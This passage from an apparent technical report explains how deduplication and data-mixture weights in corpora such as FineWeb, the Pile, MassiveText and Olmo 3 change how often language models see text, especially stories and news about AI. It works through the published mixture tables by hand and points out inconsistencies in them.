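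They also tried lighter searches for duplicates across snapshots. Keeping one document per web address removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting models did worse. This suggests that most of the repetition between snapshots comes from Common Crawl revisiting the same addresses, and less from copies on other sites. The 71.5% also includes some text that isn't repeated, because a news site's front page keeps the same address but has different text every week.

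This repetition can go unnoticed in small experiments. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 100 identical snapshots with 200 billion tokens each. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, although each had 100 copies in the corpus. In a sample of 1 trillion tokens, most documents appeared several times and some up to 16 times. A developer who tests a corpus with a short run could conclude that it has few duplicates, and then train a large model on many copies of the same pages.

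Archives that repeatedly download the same news sites have even more copies. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a corpus from the Portuguese web archive, which downloads some news sites every day. Removing near-duplicates within each of the archive's collections cut the corpus by about 80%, from 731 million documents to 148 million. They link this especially to collections with a lot of news. In an invented example where deduplication removes 90% of the news and 70% of everything else, the multiplier for news relative to other text would be 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33. That is a much larger relative reduction than the 0.89 from RealNews and C4.

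### Copies left in finished datasets

Li and colleagues checked how many near-duplicates remained in open datasets after the datasets' makers had removed duplicates. They ran one MinHash search over each whole dataset and counted the documents it would remove.

| Dataset | Earlier duplicate removal | Documents a full search would remove |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, official release | MinHash and suffix array, apparently in one search | 0% |
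| Dolma V1 | Exact matching, in one search | 43%, or 36% without empty documents |
| RefinedWeb, rebuilt by Li and colleagues | MinHash and suffix array, in 16 parts | 45% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Bloom filter, in 100 parts | 85% |

A Bloom filter is a compact record of the word sequences that have already appeared. For DCLM-Baseline, the software dropped a document if more than 80% of its 13-token sequences had appeared before, even if they were spread across several earlier documents. MinHash instead compares documents in pairs, so each method leaves some text that the other would remove. Li and colleagues also split the corpus into 100 parts and removed duplicates only within each part, so a text could survive once in every part.

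If a full search for duplicates would remove 85% of DCLM-Baseline, then the dataset contains an average of 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, copies of each distinct text. A developer who trains for 2 trillion tokens on its 3.8 trillion appears to make 0.53 passes over the data. But if documents are equally long, the dataset has only 0.57 trillion unique tokens, so the model makes about 3.5 passes over them. The number of copies will vary widely, from one for some texts to dozens for others.

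The same deduplication method can remove a larger share of a larger pool. In one test, a Bloom filter removed 29% of the tokens from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion, because each document in the larger pool had more others to match. The share removed also depends on the method. In a pool of 76 billion tokens, removing exact copies of documents cut 13% of the tokens, MinHash cut 18%, the Bloom filter cut 26% and the suffix array cut 33%. An outsider who reads that developers "deduplicated" a corpus therefore learns little about how many copies of an AI story remain.

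The copies in DCLM-Baseline didn't seem to hurt the models trained on it. Li and colleagues suggest that duplicates may be harmful only in large amounts, or that searching for duplicates across the whole dataset at once may remove too many good documents. The second explanation fits what Penedo and colleagues saw in the 2013 snapshot. Either way, developers have no strong reason to remove every copy, so models will probably keep seeing long-lived pages more than once.

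### Which copy survives

Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, searched for duplicates across 21 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and kept the newest page from any matching pair. This reduced 646 million pages to 186 million. Fewer than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 remained, and fewer than 20% of those from around 2020.

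Their settings aimed to catch pairs with a similarity of 0.9, a strict standard for what counts as a copy. They used 40 buckets of 20 numbers and runs of five characters instead of words. The formula gives a 99% chance of a match at 0.9, though the paper reports 92.5%, and only a 37% chance at 0.8.

The surviving pages have much later dates than the original collection, but these dates record when Common Crawl visited the pages. An article from 2020 that was still online in 2023 survives with a 2023 date. Keeping the newest copy mainly determines which version of a page the model is trained on. That version may include a later correction, an added paragraph or a longer comment thread.

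Removing duplicates across all snapshots reduces older writing's share of the training data, whichever copy the software keeps. An article that was online throughout could have 21 copies, while one from spring 2023 might have two. Deduplication leaves one copy of each, so the older article goes from about ten times the newer one's exposure to the same exposure.

This could raise the share of text about AI. When every cluster shrinks to one document, the fraction of a topic's documents that survives is 1 divided by its average number of copies, so

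multiplier = average copies of all texts / average copies of AI texts

The Japanese pages had about 3.5 copies on average. AI pages may have fewer, because people wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and recent pages have had less time to build up copies. If AI texts averaged 2 copies, an invented figure, duplicate removal would raise their share by a factor of about 1.7. This would more than cancel the drop caused by news being repeated more than other text. Counting AI pages before and after duplicate removal would test this, but Okazaki and colleagues didn't report topics.

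### Putting copies back

For FineWeb2, which covers languages other than English, Penedo and colleagues searched for duplicates across all snapshots. Their software keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates and records the cluster's original size. After quality filtering, it repeats some documents according to that size, a step they call rehydration.

The number of repeats depends on the results of the quality filters. In French, the filters removed an above-average fraction of documents that had no copies and of documents with very many copies. Documents with a moderate number of copies had the lowest removal rates. The cluster size (number of copies) with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so the software includes those documents ten times. Cluster sizes with removal rates above the overall rate get a weight of 1, and the rest get weights between 1 and 10.

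For example, the filters might remove 40% of all documents but only 25% of those with the best cluster size. A cluster size with a removal rate of 30% is a third of the way from 25% to 40%, so its weight is a third of the way from 10 to 1, which is 7. The weight can exceed the number of copies that existed. If the filters removed the smallest share of documents with five copies, the software would include each of those documents ten times.

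Training on the rehydrated data generally improved test scores. The paper contrasts the FineWeb2 rule with a 2024 scheme by Tang and colleagues, who chose the weights by hand. They repeated documents with 2 to 5 copies three times, and documents with over 1,000 copies ten times. Under the FineWeb2 rule, a document with 5,000 copies would usually get a weight of 1, because the most widely copied text tends to be poor. The choice between the two schemes could change a model's exposure to a very widely copied text tenfold.

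Vinagre and colleagues store similar weights with their Portuguese corpus. The weights rise with cluster size but are capped for very large clusters that look like spam or page templates. Developers can choose whether to use them, so two models trained on the same corpus could see quite different numbers of copies.

### What happens to AI narratives

Duplicate removal treats copied stories about AI very differently from retold ones.

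| Kind of text | MinHash | Exact substring matching |
|---|---|---|
| Agency story with light edits on many sites | Usually leaves one copy | Deletes shared passages from the other copies |
| Mirror of a page | Leaves one copy | Deletes the repeated text |
| Long quotation from a novel in separate reviews | Leaves all the reviews | Deletes the quotation from all but one |
| Plot summaries by different people | Leaves all of them | Leaves all of them |
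| Translation | Leaves it | Leaves it |

These results apply within the part of the corpus that the software searches, so an agency story can still survive once in each snapshot.

A website can mirror its own pages at other addresses. Lee and colleagues' list of the RealNews addresses with the highest rates of near-duplicates includes the "dev" and "ftp" addresses of Screen Rant, a film and television site. At one, 91% of 70 pages were near-duplicates, and at the other, 85% of 20 were. A Screen Rant article about a film with a murderous robot could easily be in a crawl twice, even if no other site had copied it.

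None of these papers measured how many retellings survive, but the match formula makes it fairly clear that most do. As Lee and colleagues point out, people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one copies the other or both quote the same source. Two people who separately summarise the plot of *The Terminator* will share names and a few stock phrases, but few runs of five words. Even if their similarity were 0.2, which would be high, the chance of a match under FineWeb's settings would be about 1 in 28,000. A copied summary with every fifth word changed shares no 5-grams with the original, so it survives too. News stories reworded with a language model probably go undetected for the same reason.

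Removing duplicates changes the mix of AI narratives. In an invented example with much heavier copying than in RealNews, one snapshot has 1,000 pages of AI narrative. Of these, 600 are copies of 30 agency stories, each on 20 sites, and 400 are summaries, reviews and forum posts that people wrote separately. If MinHash catches every copy and keeps one page per story, 430 pages are left, and the agency stories fall from 60% of the pages to 7%. If the software keeps 56% of the whole snapshot, as FineWeb's did on average by tokens, the multiplier for AI narratives' share is 0.43 / 0.56, or about 0.77.

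Rehydration would undo part of this. If each agency story had a weight of 7 and each separately written page had a weight of 1, there would be 210 copies of agency stories and 400 other pages, so agency stories would make up about 34% of the total. The difference would be smaller if the other pages had also been online for years, because cluster size includes repeated downloads of the same page as well as copies on other sites.

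After thorough duplicate removal, the amount of text about an event or a film depends mainly on how many people wrote their own account of it. A syndicated report that nobody discussed shrinks to almost nothing. The reviews, fan discussions and plot summaries of a famous film about a hostile AI remain because their wording differs, so the model still sees the same plot many times. Counting copies of the film's script or encyclopedia article would miss most of that exposure.

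### Matching by meaning

Removing retellings would require a method that compares meaning, such as SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2023. A neural network turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. SemDeDup groups documents with similar embeddings and drops those that are too close to another in their group. Two plot summaries of the same film could then count as duplicates even if they share no sentences.

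The number of AI narratives this method would remove depends on its similarity cut-off. A strict cut-off might remove only close paraphrases, while a loose one could also treat different stories with the same plot as duplicates, such as two unrelated short stories in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. Removing these would reduce how often a model is trained on that plot, which the other methods barely affect.

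Developers of large web corpora still mostly find duplicates by comparing wording. Li and colleagues tested SemDeDup, a semantic method, among others, but built DCLM-Baseline with a Bloom filter and a quality classifier. FineWeb, FineWeb2 and the 2026 Portuguese corpus use MinHash, which Vinagre and colleagues call the standard approach at scale, though they name semantic matching as an alternative. It's reasonable to assume that nearly all separately written retellings of an AI story survive duplicate removal in such corpora.

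## Reading the published recipes of GPT-3, Chinchilla and the Pile

After filtering and removing duplicates, developers set the mixture weights. A few have published theirs in a mixture table, which lists each source's size and weight. The three tables below date from 2020 to 2022. Current models train on different mixes, but these tables are short enough to check by hand, and two of them contain inconsistent figures.

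### GPT-3's five sources

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 for 300 billion tokens on filtered Common Crawl, WebText2 (a larger version of WebText, the collection of pages linked on Reddit), two book collections, and English Wikipedia. They published the sizes, weights and epochs below. A source's natural share is its share of all unique tokens, and its multiplier is its weight divided by that share.

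| Source | Unique tokens | Weight | Epochs | Natural share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 82.2% | 0.73 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 3.8% | 5.8 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 2.4% | 3.3 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 11.0% | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 0.6% | 5.0 |

The five sources hold 499 billion tokens, of which Common Crawl holds 410 billion, so its natural share is 82.2%. Its weight is 60%, which makes its multiplier 60 / 82.2, or 0.73. Common Crawl has by far the largest weight, even though the developers cut its share by more than a quarter. Wikipedia has the smallest weight, but it is five times Wikipedia's natural share.

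GPT-3's developers trained it on two book collections. They more than tripled the share of Books1 but cut the share of Books2, which is over four times as large. Together, the two collections made up 13.4% of the unique tokens and 16% of the tokens seen in training, a multiplier of about 1.2. A novel about a robot appears about twice in training if it is in Books1, but has a 43% chance of appearing at all if it is in Books2. Brown and colleagues write that they sampled more often from the sources they considered higher in quality. They describe both collections only as internet-based books, so outsiders can't tell which novels were in which collection.

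There is a quicker way to find a multiplier. Training for 300 billion tokens on 499 billion unique tokens is 0.60 epochs on average, and

multiplier = epochs of the source / average epochs

For Common Crawl, this gives 0.44 / 0.60, or 0.73 again. The two methods agree because a source's epochs are w × T / U and the average is T divided by the sum of all U's, so T cancels when you divide one by the other. A source gains share only if its epochs exceed the average.

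The overall multiplier for text about AI is an average of the source multipliers, weighted by where the AI text is:

multiplier for AI text = Σ (fraction of all unique AI text that is in source s × multiplier of s)

As an invented example, suppose 85% of the AI text was in filtered Common Crawl, 10% in WebText2 and 5% in Books2. Weighting would multiply AI text's share by 0.85 × 0.73 + 0.10 × 5.8 + 0.05 × 0.73, or about 1.24. That is a rise of about a quarter, even though the developers gave less weight to the two sources that hold 90% of the AI text.

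### Checking the table against itself

The weights add up to 101%. Rounding can explain this, since each of the five figures could be off by half a percentage point.

We can check the epochs column with the formula w × T / U, which gives the published figure for Common Crawl and nearly the same figure for Books2. For Books1 it gives 2.0 instead of 1.9, and for Wikipedia 3.0 instead of 3.4. Rounding can explain these differences. A weight of "3%" could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and a size of "3 billion" could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 billion, so Wikipedia's true figure could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.2 epochs.

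Brown and colleagues published 2.9 epochs for WebText2, but the formula gives 22% × 300 / 19, or about 3.5, and rounding can only lower that to 3.3. They most likely calculated the epochs from a different dataset size. OpenAI had earlier counted 22.9 billion tokens in WebText2, and 22% × 300 / 22.9 is 2.9. With that size, WebText2's multiplier would be 4.8 instead of 5.8.

### What a fraction of an epoch means for one page

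GPT-3's sampler doesn't pick a document again until it has gone through the whole source. At 0.44 epochs, a Common Crawl page therefore has a 44% chance of appearing once and no chance of appearing twice. At 2.9 epochs, every WebText2 page appears at least twice, and 90% appear three times.

Other samplers can produce the same averages but show individual pages a different number of times. If the software picked each page independently, a page at 0.44 epochs would have a 64% chance of never appearing and a 7% chance of appearing more than once. About 5% of WebText2 pages would never appear.

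Brown and colleagues also removed copies of WebText pages from Common Crawl, so the model mostly saw a page that was in both at WebText2's higher rate. If two equally good essays about AI risk both passed the quality filter, but only one was linked on Reddit and got a few upvotes, GPT-3 would have seen that one 2.9 times on average and the other 0.44 times, a more than sixfold difference.

### More than one epoch, but a smaller share

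The Pile is a public corpus that EleutherAI, an open research group, built from 22 sources. The paper *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of each source in gibibytes (GiB), a unit of about 1.07 billion bytes. EleutherAI built the repeats into the dataset itself, so one pass through the weighted Pile includes its Wikipedia articles three times.

The Pile's sources total 825 GiB before weighting and 1,254 GiB after, an average of 1.52 epochs. The selection below covers the sources most relevant to AI narratives, plus code for comparison. The token shares use the tokens per byte that Gao and colleagues measured for each source.

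| Source | Epochs | Natural share (bytes) | Weight (bytes) | Multiplier | Weight (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (filtered Common Crawl) | 1 | 27.5% | 18.1% | 0.66 | 14.2% |
| Books3 | 1.5 | 12.2% | 12.1% | 0.99 | 10.3% |
| GitHub (code) | 1 | 11.5% | 7.6% | 0.66 | 11.5% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 2 | 7.6% | 10.0% | 1.32 | 8.4% |
| OpenSubtitles (film and television) | 1.5 | 1.57% | 1.55% | 0.99 | 1.5% |
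| Project Gutenberg (books from before 1919) | 2.5 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.64 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.77% | 1.53% | 1.97 | 1.2% |
| Hacker News (comments) | 2 | 0.47% | 0.62% | 1.32 | 0.6% |

Pile-CC appears once in the Pile's training mix, and its share falls by a third because most other sources appear more than once. Half of the books in Books3 appear twice, which leaves the collection's share almost unchanged. Three epochs of Wikipedia only double its share. A similar number of passes raised Wikipedia's share about fivefold in GPT-3, where the average was 0.60 epochs.

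Gao and colleagues chose the weights mainly by judgement. They raised the weight of academic text the most because they considered it the highest quality, and they raised the weights of small sources so that these would have a noticeable effect. They allowed no source more than three epochs and tried to keep each to two or fewer, a limit that only Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg exceed.

The natural shares also depend on choices the team made before weighting. They divided Common Crawl's files from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks and processed only 22 of them, or 0.6%. If they had processed 44 and kept the same weights, Pile-CC would have been twice as large, its natural share would have been 43%, and its multiplier would have been 0.42 instead of 0.66. The model would have seen the same amount of Common Crawl text, but twice as many different pages, each half as often. Because a multiplier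 is only meaningful relative to a particular collection, it can't be used to compare how much two developers valued web text.

### Bytes and tokens

Gao and colleagues published the weights as shares of bytes, but a model processes tokens. Pile-CC has about 4.4 bytes per token, code has about 2.3, and a set of mathematics problems has only 1.2. Measured in tokens, Pile-CC's weight falls from 18.1% to 14.2%, and code's rises from 7.6% to 11.5%. Treating the published weights as token shares would overestimate how much web text a model sees by about a quarter.

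Converting to tokens barely changes the multipliers, because it affects the shares before and after weighting in almost the same way. Pile-CC's multiplier is 0.65 in tokens instead of 0.66. These figures use the tokenizer of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers give somewhat different counts.

File sizes can also mislead because of compression. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl at 570 gigabytes and about 400 billion tokens. That is 1.4 bytes per token, about a third of the usual four for English web text, so the 570 gigabytes must be a compressed size. Dividing it by four bytes per token would give only about 140 billion tokens.

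### Copies between the Pile's sources

Gao and colleagues didn't have enough computer memory to search the whole Pile for duplicates, so they searched only within OpenWebText2 and within Pile-CC. They aimed to catch documents with a similarity of 0.5 or more, and removed 28% of OpenWebText2 and 26% of Pile-CC.

The Pile's developers didn't search for duplicates between OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC, so a news report about AI that is in both appears three times in the weighted Pile, twice through OpenWebText2 and once through Pile-CC. GPT-3's developers tried to remove this kind of overlap.

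A book can also appear in more than one part of the Pile. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel with a long passage on how machines might come to rule people, is old enough for Project Gutenberg. If it is in the Pile's Gutenberg collection and Books3 has one modern edition, the weighted Pile contains an average of 4 copies (2.5 from Gutenberg and 1.5 from Books3).

### How many times models went through the Pile

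How often a model saw each document also depends on how long it trained. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 public models, two at each of eight sizes. One model of each size trained on the Pile and the other on a version without near-duplicates, both for 300 billion tokens.

By the Pythia team's count, the standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the first set of models went through 90% of it. (The team also gives its size as 300 billion at one point.) The model card *pythia 70m* describes this as "just under 1 epoch", but the models saw each Wikipedia article about 2.7 times on average because the Pile already contains repeated copies.

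The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so the Pythia models trained on it for 1.45 passes. Removing near-duplicates seems to have removed the Pile's built-in repeats as well. Gao and colleagues' figures imply that, with GPT-2's tokenizer, the Pile has about 257 billion tokens without the repeats and 393 billion with them. The Pythia models use a tokenizer trained on the Pile, which should need fewer tokens for the same text, so their count of 334 billion for the original Pile must include the repeats. Scaling the 257 billion down in the same proportion gives about 218 billion, only a little more than the deduplicated Pile's 207 billion.

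If so, the two versions of each model saw quite different mixtures. These are the average numbers of times that they saw one document:

| Document | Standard Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Web page in Pile-CC | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Novel in Books3 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| News report in OpenWebText2 | 1.8 | 1.45 |
| Wikipedia article | 2.7 | 1.45 |

Comparing the two versions to study duplicates also means comparing two sets of mixture weights. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication in their models, unlike most earlier work. They suggest this may be because the Pile's repeats come partly from deliberate upsampling, which might not do the harm usually expected from duplicates.

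The training software packs documents into fixed-length sequences, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that these sequences can differ between the first pass over the deduplicated Pile and the extra half-pass. A story about an AI might be cut at a different sentence the second time and follow a different document.

The Pile's weights don't apply to every model associated with it. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists several models trained on the Pile, including GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and others whose developers used only some of its sources. For the second group, readers have to get the weights from each model's developers.

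### Chinchilla and the corpus behind it

DeepMind trained its 2022 model Chinchilla for 1.4 trillion tokens on MassiveText. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes this corpus, which DeepMind had built for its earlier model Gopher. MassiveWeb, DeepMind's filtered collection of web pages, has the largest weight.

The table below combines DeepMind's published figures for the two models. The disk and token shares are calculated from the published sizes, and the multiplier is based on tokens.

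| Source | Share of disk size | Unique tokens | Share of tokens | Chinchilla's weight | Multiplier | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb | 18.0% | 506 billion | 21.5% | 45% | 2.1 | 1.24 |
| Books | 19.9% | 560 billion | 23.8% | 30% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| C4 | 7.1% | 182 billion | 7.7% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| News | 25.6% | 676 billion | 28.8% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| GitHub | 29.4% | 422 billion | 18.0% | 4% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
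| Wikipedia | 0.01% | 4 billion | 0.17% | 1% | 5.9 | 3.40 |

Books make up about 20% of the dataset's disk size but 30% of training, while news makes up about 26% of disk size but 10% of training. Measured in tokens instead of disk size, the increase for books is smaller and the decrease for news is larger. News is the largest source in tokens, but training uses only about a fifth of it.

Chinchilla's published disk size for Wikipedia can't be right, but its epoch count is fine. The disk size is 0.001 terabytes, or 1 gigabyte, for 6 million articles, which leaves about 170 bytes, or roughly two sentences, per article. At the 4.18 bytes per token that Rae and colleagues measured for Wikipedia, 1 gigabyte is about 0.24 billion tokens. Chinchilla drew 14 billion tokens from Wikipedia, so each article would have appeared about 58 times in training. The published figure of 3.40 epochs implies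 4.1 billion tokens, or about 17 gigabytes. This agrees with the 4 billion tokens that Rae and colleagues list and is close to the 3 billion in GPT-3's Wikipedia.

The disk size for code doesn't fit either. At 2.07 bytes per token, 422 billion tokens of code should take up about 0.9 terabytes, but the published size is 3.1 terabytes. In the other four rows, the disk sizes and token counts roughly agree. The inflated size for code makes every other source's natural share look too small, so the token shares are a better guide. Using disk sizes, the multiplier for books would be 1.5 instead of 1.3.

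A document's exposure can also change when its source's weight doesn't. News had a weight of 10% in both DeepMind models, but Gopher trained for 300 billion tokens in total, covering 0.04 epochs of the news source, while Chinchilla trained for 1.4 trillion, covering 0.21 epochs. The average news report about AI was therefore nearly five times as likely to appear in Chinchilla's training as in Gopher's.

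An average number of epochs can also hide differences between documents in the same source. According to Rae and colleagues, DeepMind's software picks a document at random and cuts out a piece of up to 30,720 bytes, or about 7,000 tokens. The average book has 120,000 tokens, so one piece covers about 6% of it. Each book is equally likely to be picked, so the software draws any given passage of a 60,000-token novel about twice as often as a passage of a 120,000-token one.

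If the picks are independent and DeepMind used the same software for Chinchilla, then at 0.75 epochs the model never saw about 47% of the average book. With a sampler like GPT-3's, it would have missed only 25%.

### Weights chosen by test results

DeepMind chose Gopher's weights partly by experiment. Rae and colleagues fixed code at 3%, because they wanted the model to train mainly on text but still see some code. They fixed Wikipedia at 2% so that the model would see all of it at least once, and the formula gives 1.5 epochs. They then tried seven ways of dividing the remaining 95% among MassiveWeb, books, news and C4.

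They compared the seven by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on four test sets. These were Wikipedia articles, passages from books, web pages from C4, and news summaries from the Curation Corpus. A high share of books reduced the loss on the book passages, and more C4 reduced the loss on the C4 pages. The team chose 50% MassiveWeb, 30% books, 10% news and 10% C4. This mix did well on all four sets and best on the news summaries.

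Scaled to 95%, the chosen share of books is 28.5%, but the published weight is 27%. The other three figures match after rounding up. DeepMind may have lowered the figure for books to make the column add up to 100%. Chinchilla's weights differ slightly, with 30% for books and 45% for MassiveWeb.

None of the four tests was about AI, but moving 10 of those 100 points from news to books would replace 28.5 billion tokens of news with book text over Gopher's training. The model would see fewer reports about real AI systems and probably more novels about imaginary ones. A developer could make this change because of a small difference in loss, without considering how it would change what the model reads about AI. Only seven combinations were tested, so a very different mix might have done as well or better.

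### Where the fiction, news and forum posts are

The developers' descriptions give a rough idea of which sources contain the main kinds of AI narrative. The number after each source is its multiplier.

| Kind of text | GPT-3 | The Pile | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Books1 (3.3), Books2 (0.73) | Books3, BookCorpus2 and OpenSubtitles (0.99 each), Project Gutenberg (1.64) | Books (1.3) |
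| News | WebText2 (4.8 to 5.8), Common Crawl (0.73) | OpenWebText2 (1.32), Pile-CC (0.66) | News (0.35), MassiveWeb (2.1), C4 (1.3) |
| Forum posts | Common Crawl (0.73) | Hacker News and Stack Exchange (1.32 each), Pile-CC (0.66) | MassiveWeb (2.1), C4 (1.3) |

The three recipes weight news very differently. GPT-3's developers greatly raised the share of news that people had linked on Reddit, while DeepMind cut its dedicated news source by about two-thirds. Some news also reached Chinchilla through MassiveWeb, whose share DeepMind doubled. Neither table shows that developers in general favour or avoid news about AI.

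Most of the fiction in these corpora comes from whole books. Books3 mixes fiction with nonfiction, and BookCorpus2 has 17,868 books by as yet unpublished authors. Gao and colleagues considered adding the hundreds of gibibytes of fan fiction available online, but left it out because other sources were easier to obtain. Short amateur stories about AI could therefore get into the Pile mainly through Pile-CC, which has the lowest multiplier. OpenSubtitles adds dialogue from films and television series, though the subtitles of a film about a hostile computer leave out everything that happens without words.

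Some of the Pile's forum text comes from sites whose users know a lot about computing, including Hacker News, where people discuss technology and start-ups, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites mostly about programming. Comments there are probably more likely to mention AI than comments elsewhere, but also more technical. WebText2 and OpenWebText2 contain the pages that Reddit users linked to, not the Reddit discussions themselves.

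Arguments about how AI might behave also appear in academic writing. The Pile includes philosophy papers and computer science preprints at two epochs each, so both have a multiplier of 1.32.

### What a mixture table can't show

A mixture table doesn't include the share of AI text in each source, and a source's name is a weak guide to it. Books2 could contain a lot of science fiction or almost none. Without that share, a multiplier shows only whether training made a source's AI text more or less prominent, not how much of it the model saw.

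Counting familiar phrases is a poor way to estimate how much text about AI a corpus contains. Gao and colleagues counted every run of 13 words or symbols in Common Crawl. The very common ones included repetitions of "the cake is a lie", a catchphrase from *Portal*, a 2007 video game in which an AI puts the player through deadly tests. The phrase is only five words long, so these runs come from people pasting it over and over. A few pages could account for much of the count, and it doesn't measure how often anyone tells the game's story.

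The tables also leave out when people wrote the text. GPT-3's Common Crawl data covers 2016 to 2019, and the Pile's sources stop in 2020. DeepMind collected MassiveText in 2020, and its books date from 1500 to 2008. Chinchilla could therefore have seen several decades of robot novels, but no book about the deep learning systems of the 2010s. All three corpora predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so even an exact count of their AI text would be a poor guide to how much text in the same kinds of source is about AI today.

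## Counting exposure when training has several stages

GPT-3 and Chinchilla each trained on one mix throughout, so one mixture table is enough to count what they saw. Many newer models train on several mixes in turn. The first stage is long and uses a broad mix. The second, called midtraining, is short and uses a smaller mix chosen for quality. Often a third stage uses long documents to prepare the model for long inputs. A page can appear in any of these stages, so we have to count its exposure in each and add the results.

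Olmo 3 is a good model for counting exposure across stages because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | 7B model | 1% of the stage | 32B model | 1% of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Dolma 3 Mix) | 5.93 trillion | 59.3 billion | 5.5 trillion | 55 billion |
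| Midtraining | 100 billion | 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 billion |
| Long documents | 50 billion | 0.5 billion | 100 billion | 1 billion |

The team ran midtraining twice for the 32B model, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two models. Each run used 100 billion tokens, so it makes more sense to count the stage as 100 billion tokens than as 200 billion.

If stage k has T_k tokens and AI text makes up a fraction a_k of its mix, then

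AI tokens seen = Σ T_k × a_k

A 1% share of pretraining is about 59 times as much text as a 1% share of midtraining. Suppose AI text is 0.5% of the 7B model's pretraining mix and 2% of its midtraining mix. About two-thirds of the mix in the final, long-document stage is reused midtraining data, so AI text would be 1.3% of that stage if the long documents contained none. The model would see 29.7 billion AI tokens in pretraining, 2 billion in midtraining and 0.7 billion in the final stage. AI text would then be 0.53% of all training, only slightly above its pretraining share, but 1.8% of the 150 billion tokens in the last two stages. A count should give the figure for each stage as well as the total, because text seen late in training may affect a model differently.

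### The main mix

The Olmo team drew the pretraining mix from a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens. The last two columns below come from dividing the published figures.

| Source | Pool (tokens) | Mix (tokens) | Weight | Average epochs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 | 1.3 |
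| Code (Stack-Edu) | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 | 1.1 |

GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia about three times, while Olmo 3's pretraining covers only about two-thirds of it. The Olmo 3 team thought that small sources, even good ones, would make little difference among trillions of tokens and were better kept for midtraining.

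Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no separate collection of novels, unlike the corpora behind GPT-3 and Chinchilla, so fiction about AI can enter it mainly through web pages. Research on AI can also enter through the PDFs and the arXiv collection. The team describes removing duplicates within the web pages and within the PDFs, but not between the PDFs and the arXiv collection. A machine learning paper in both would appear about 3.2 times on average, if we add the two sources' epochs.

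The sources also end at different dates. The web pages and PDFs run to December 2024, but the arXiv papers stop in April 2023 and the Wikipedia text in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Olmo 3's training data therefore includes two years of web pages about chatbots but only early versions of the Wikipedia articles on them.

### What midtraining and long documents add

The midtraining mix is very different from the main one. About 57% of its tokens are synthetic, meaning a language model wrote or rewrote them.

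| Kind of text in midtraining | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 billion | 27% |
| Code, including synthetic Python | 20.0 billion | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 billion | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | 14% |
| Synthetic reasoning | 8.3 billion | 8% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 billion | 6% |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0 billion | 5% |

Some of the synthetic text reuses earlier sources in a new form. The mix includes 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions that a model wrote from Wikipedia passages, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in pretraining. Another 5.9 billion tokens are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini made from posts and comments on academic Reddit forums. A question about how neural networks learn would count as text about AI, but a search for copies of the original post or article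 wouldn't find it.

Developers can also remove AI text at this stage while leaving the web pages unchanged. When the Olmo team prepared existing collections of other models' reasoning, they filtered out passages where a model openly refers to itself as a language model. Pretraining filters don't target this type of text, in which an AI system describes itself.

Midtraining adds little to the number of times a model sees an ordinary web page. The mix takes 22.4 billion tokens from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl that holds 1.32 trillion, so a page in that subset has about a 1.7% chance of appearing. If the page appeared five times in pretraining, its expected total rises only from 5 to about 5.02. Midtraining can still change a topic's share considerably.

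Text from the small midtraining sources is more likely to be repeated. The 7B model's long-document mix includes 33 billion tokens of midtraining data, so each midtraining document has about a one-in-three chance of appearing again. The 32B model's last stage uses the same proportions but is twice as long, which raises the chance to about two in three.

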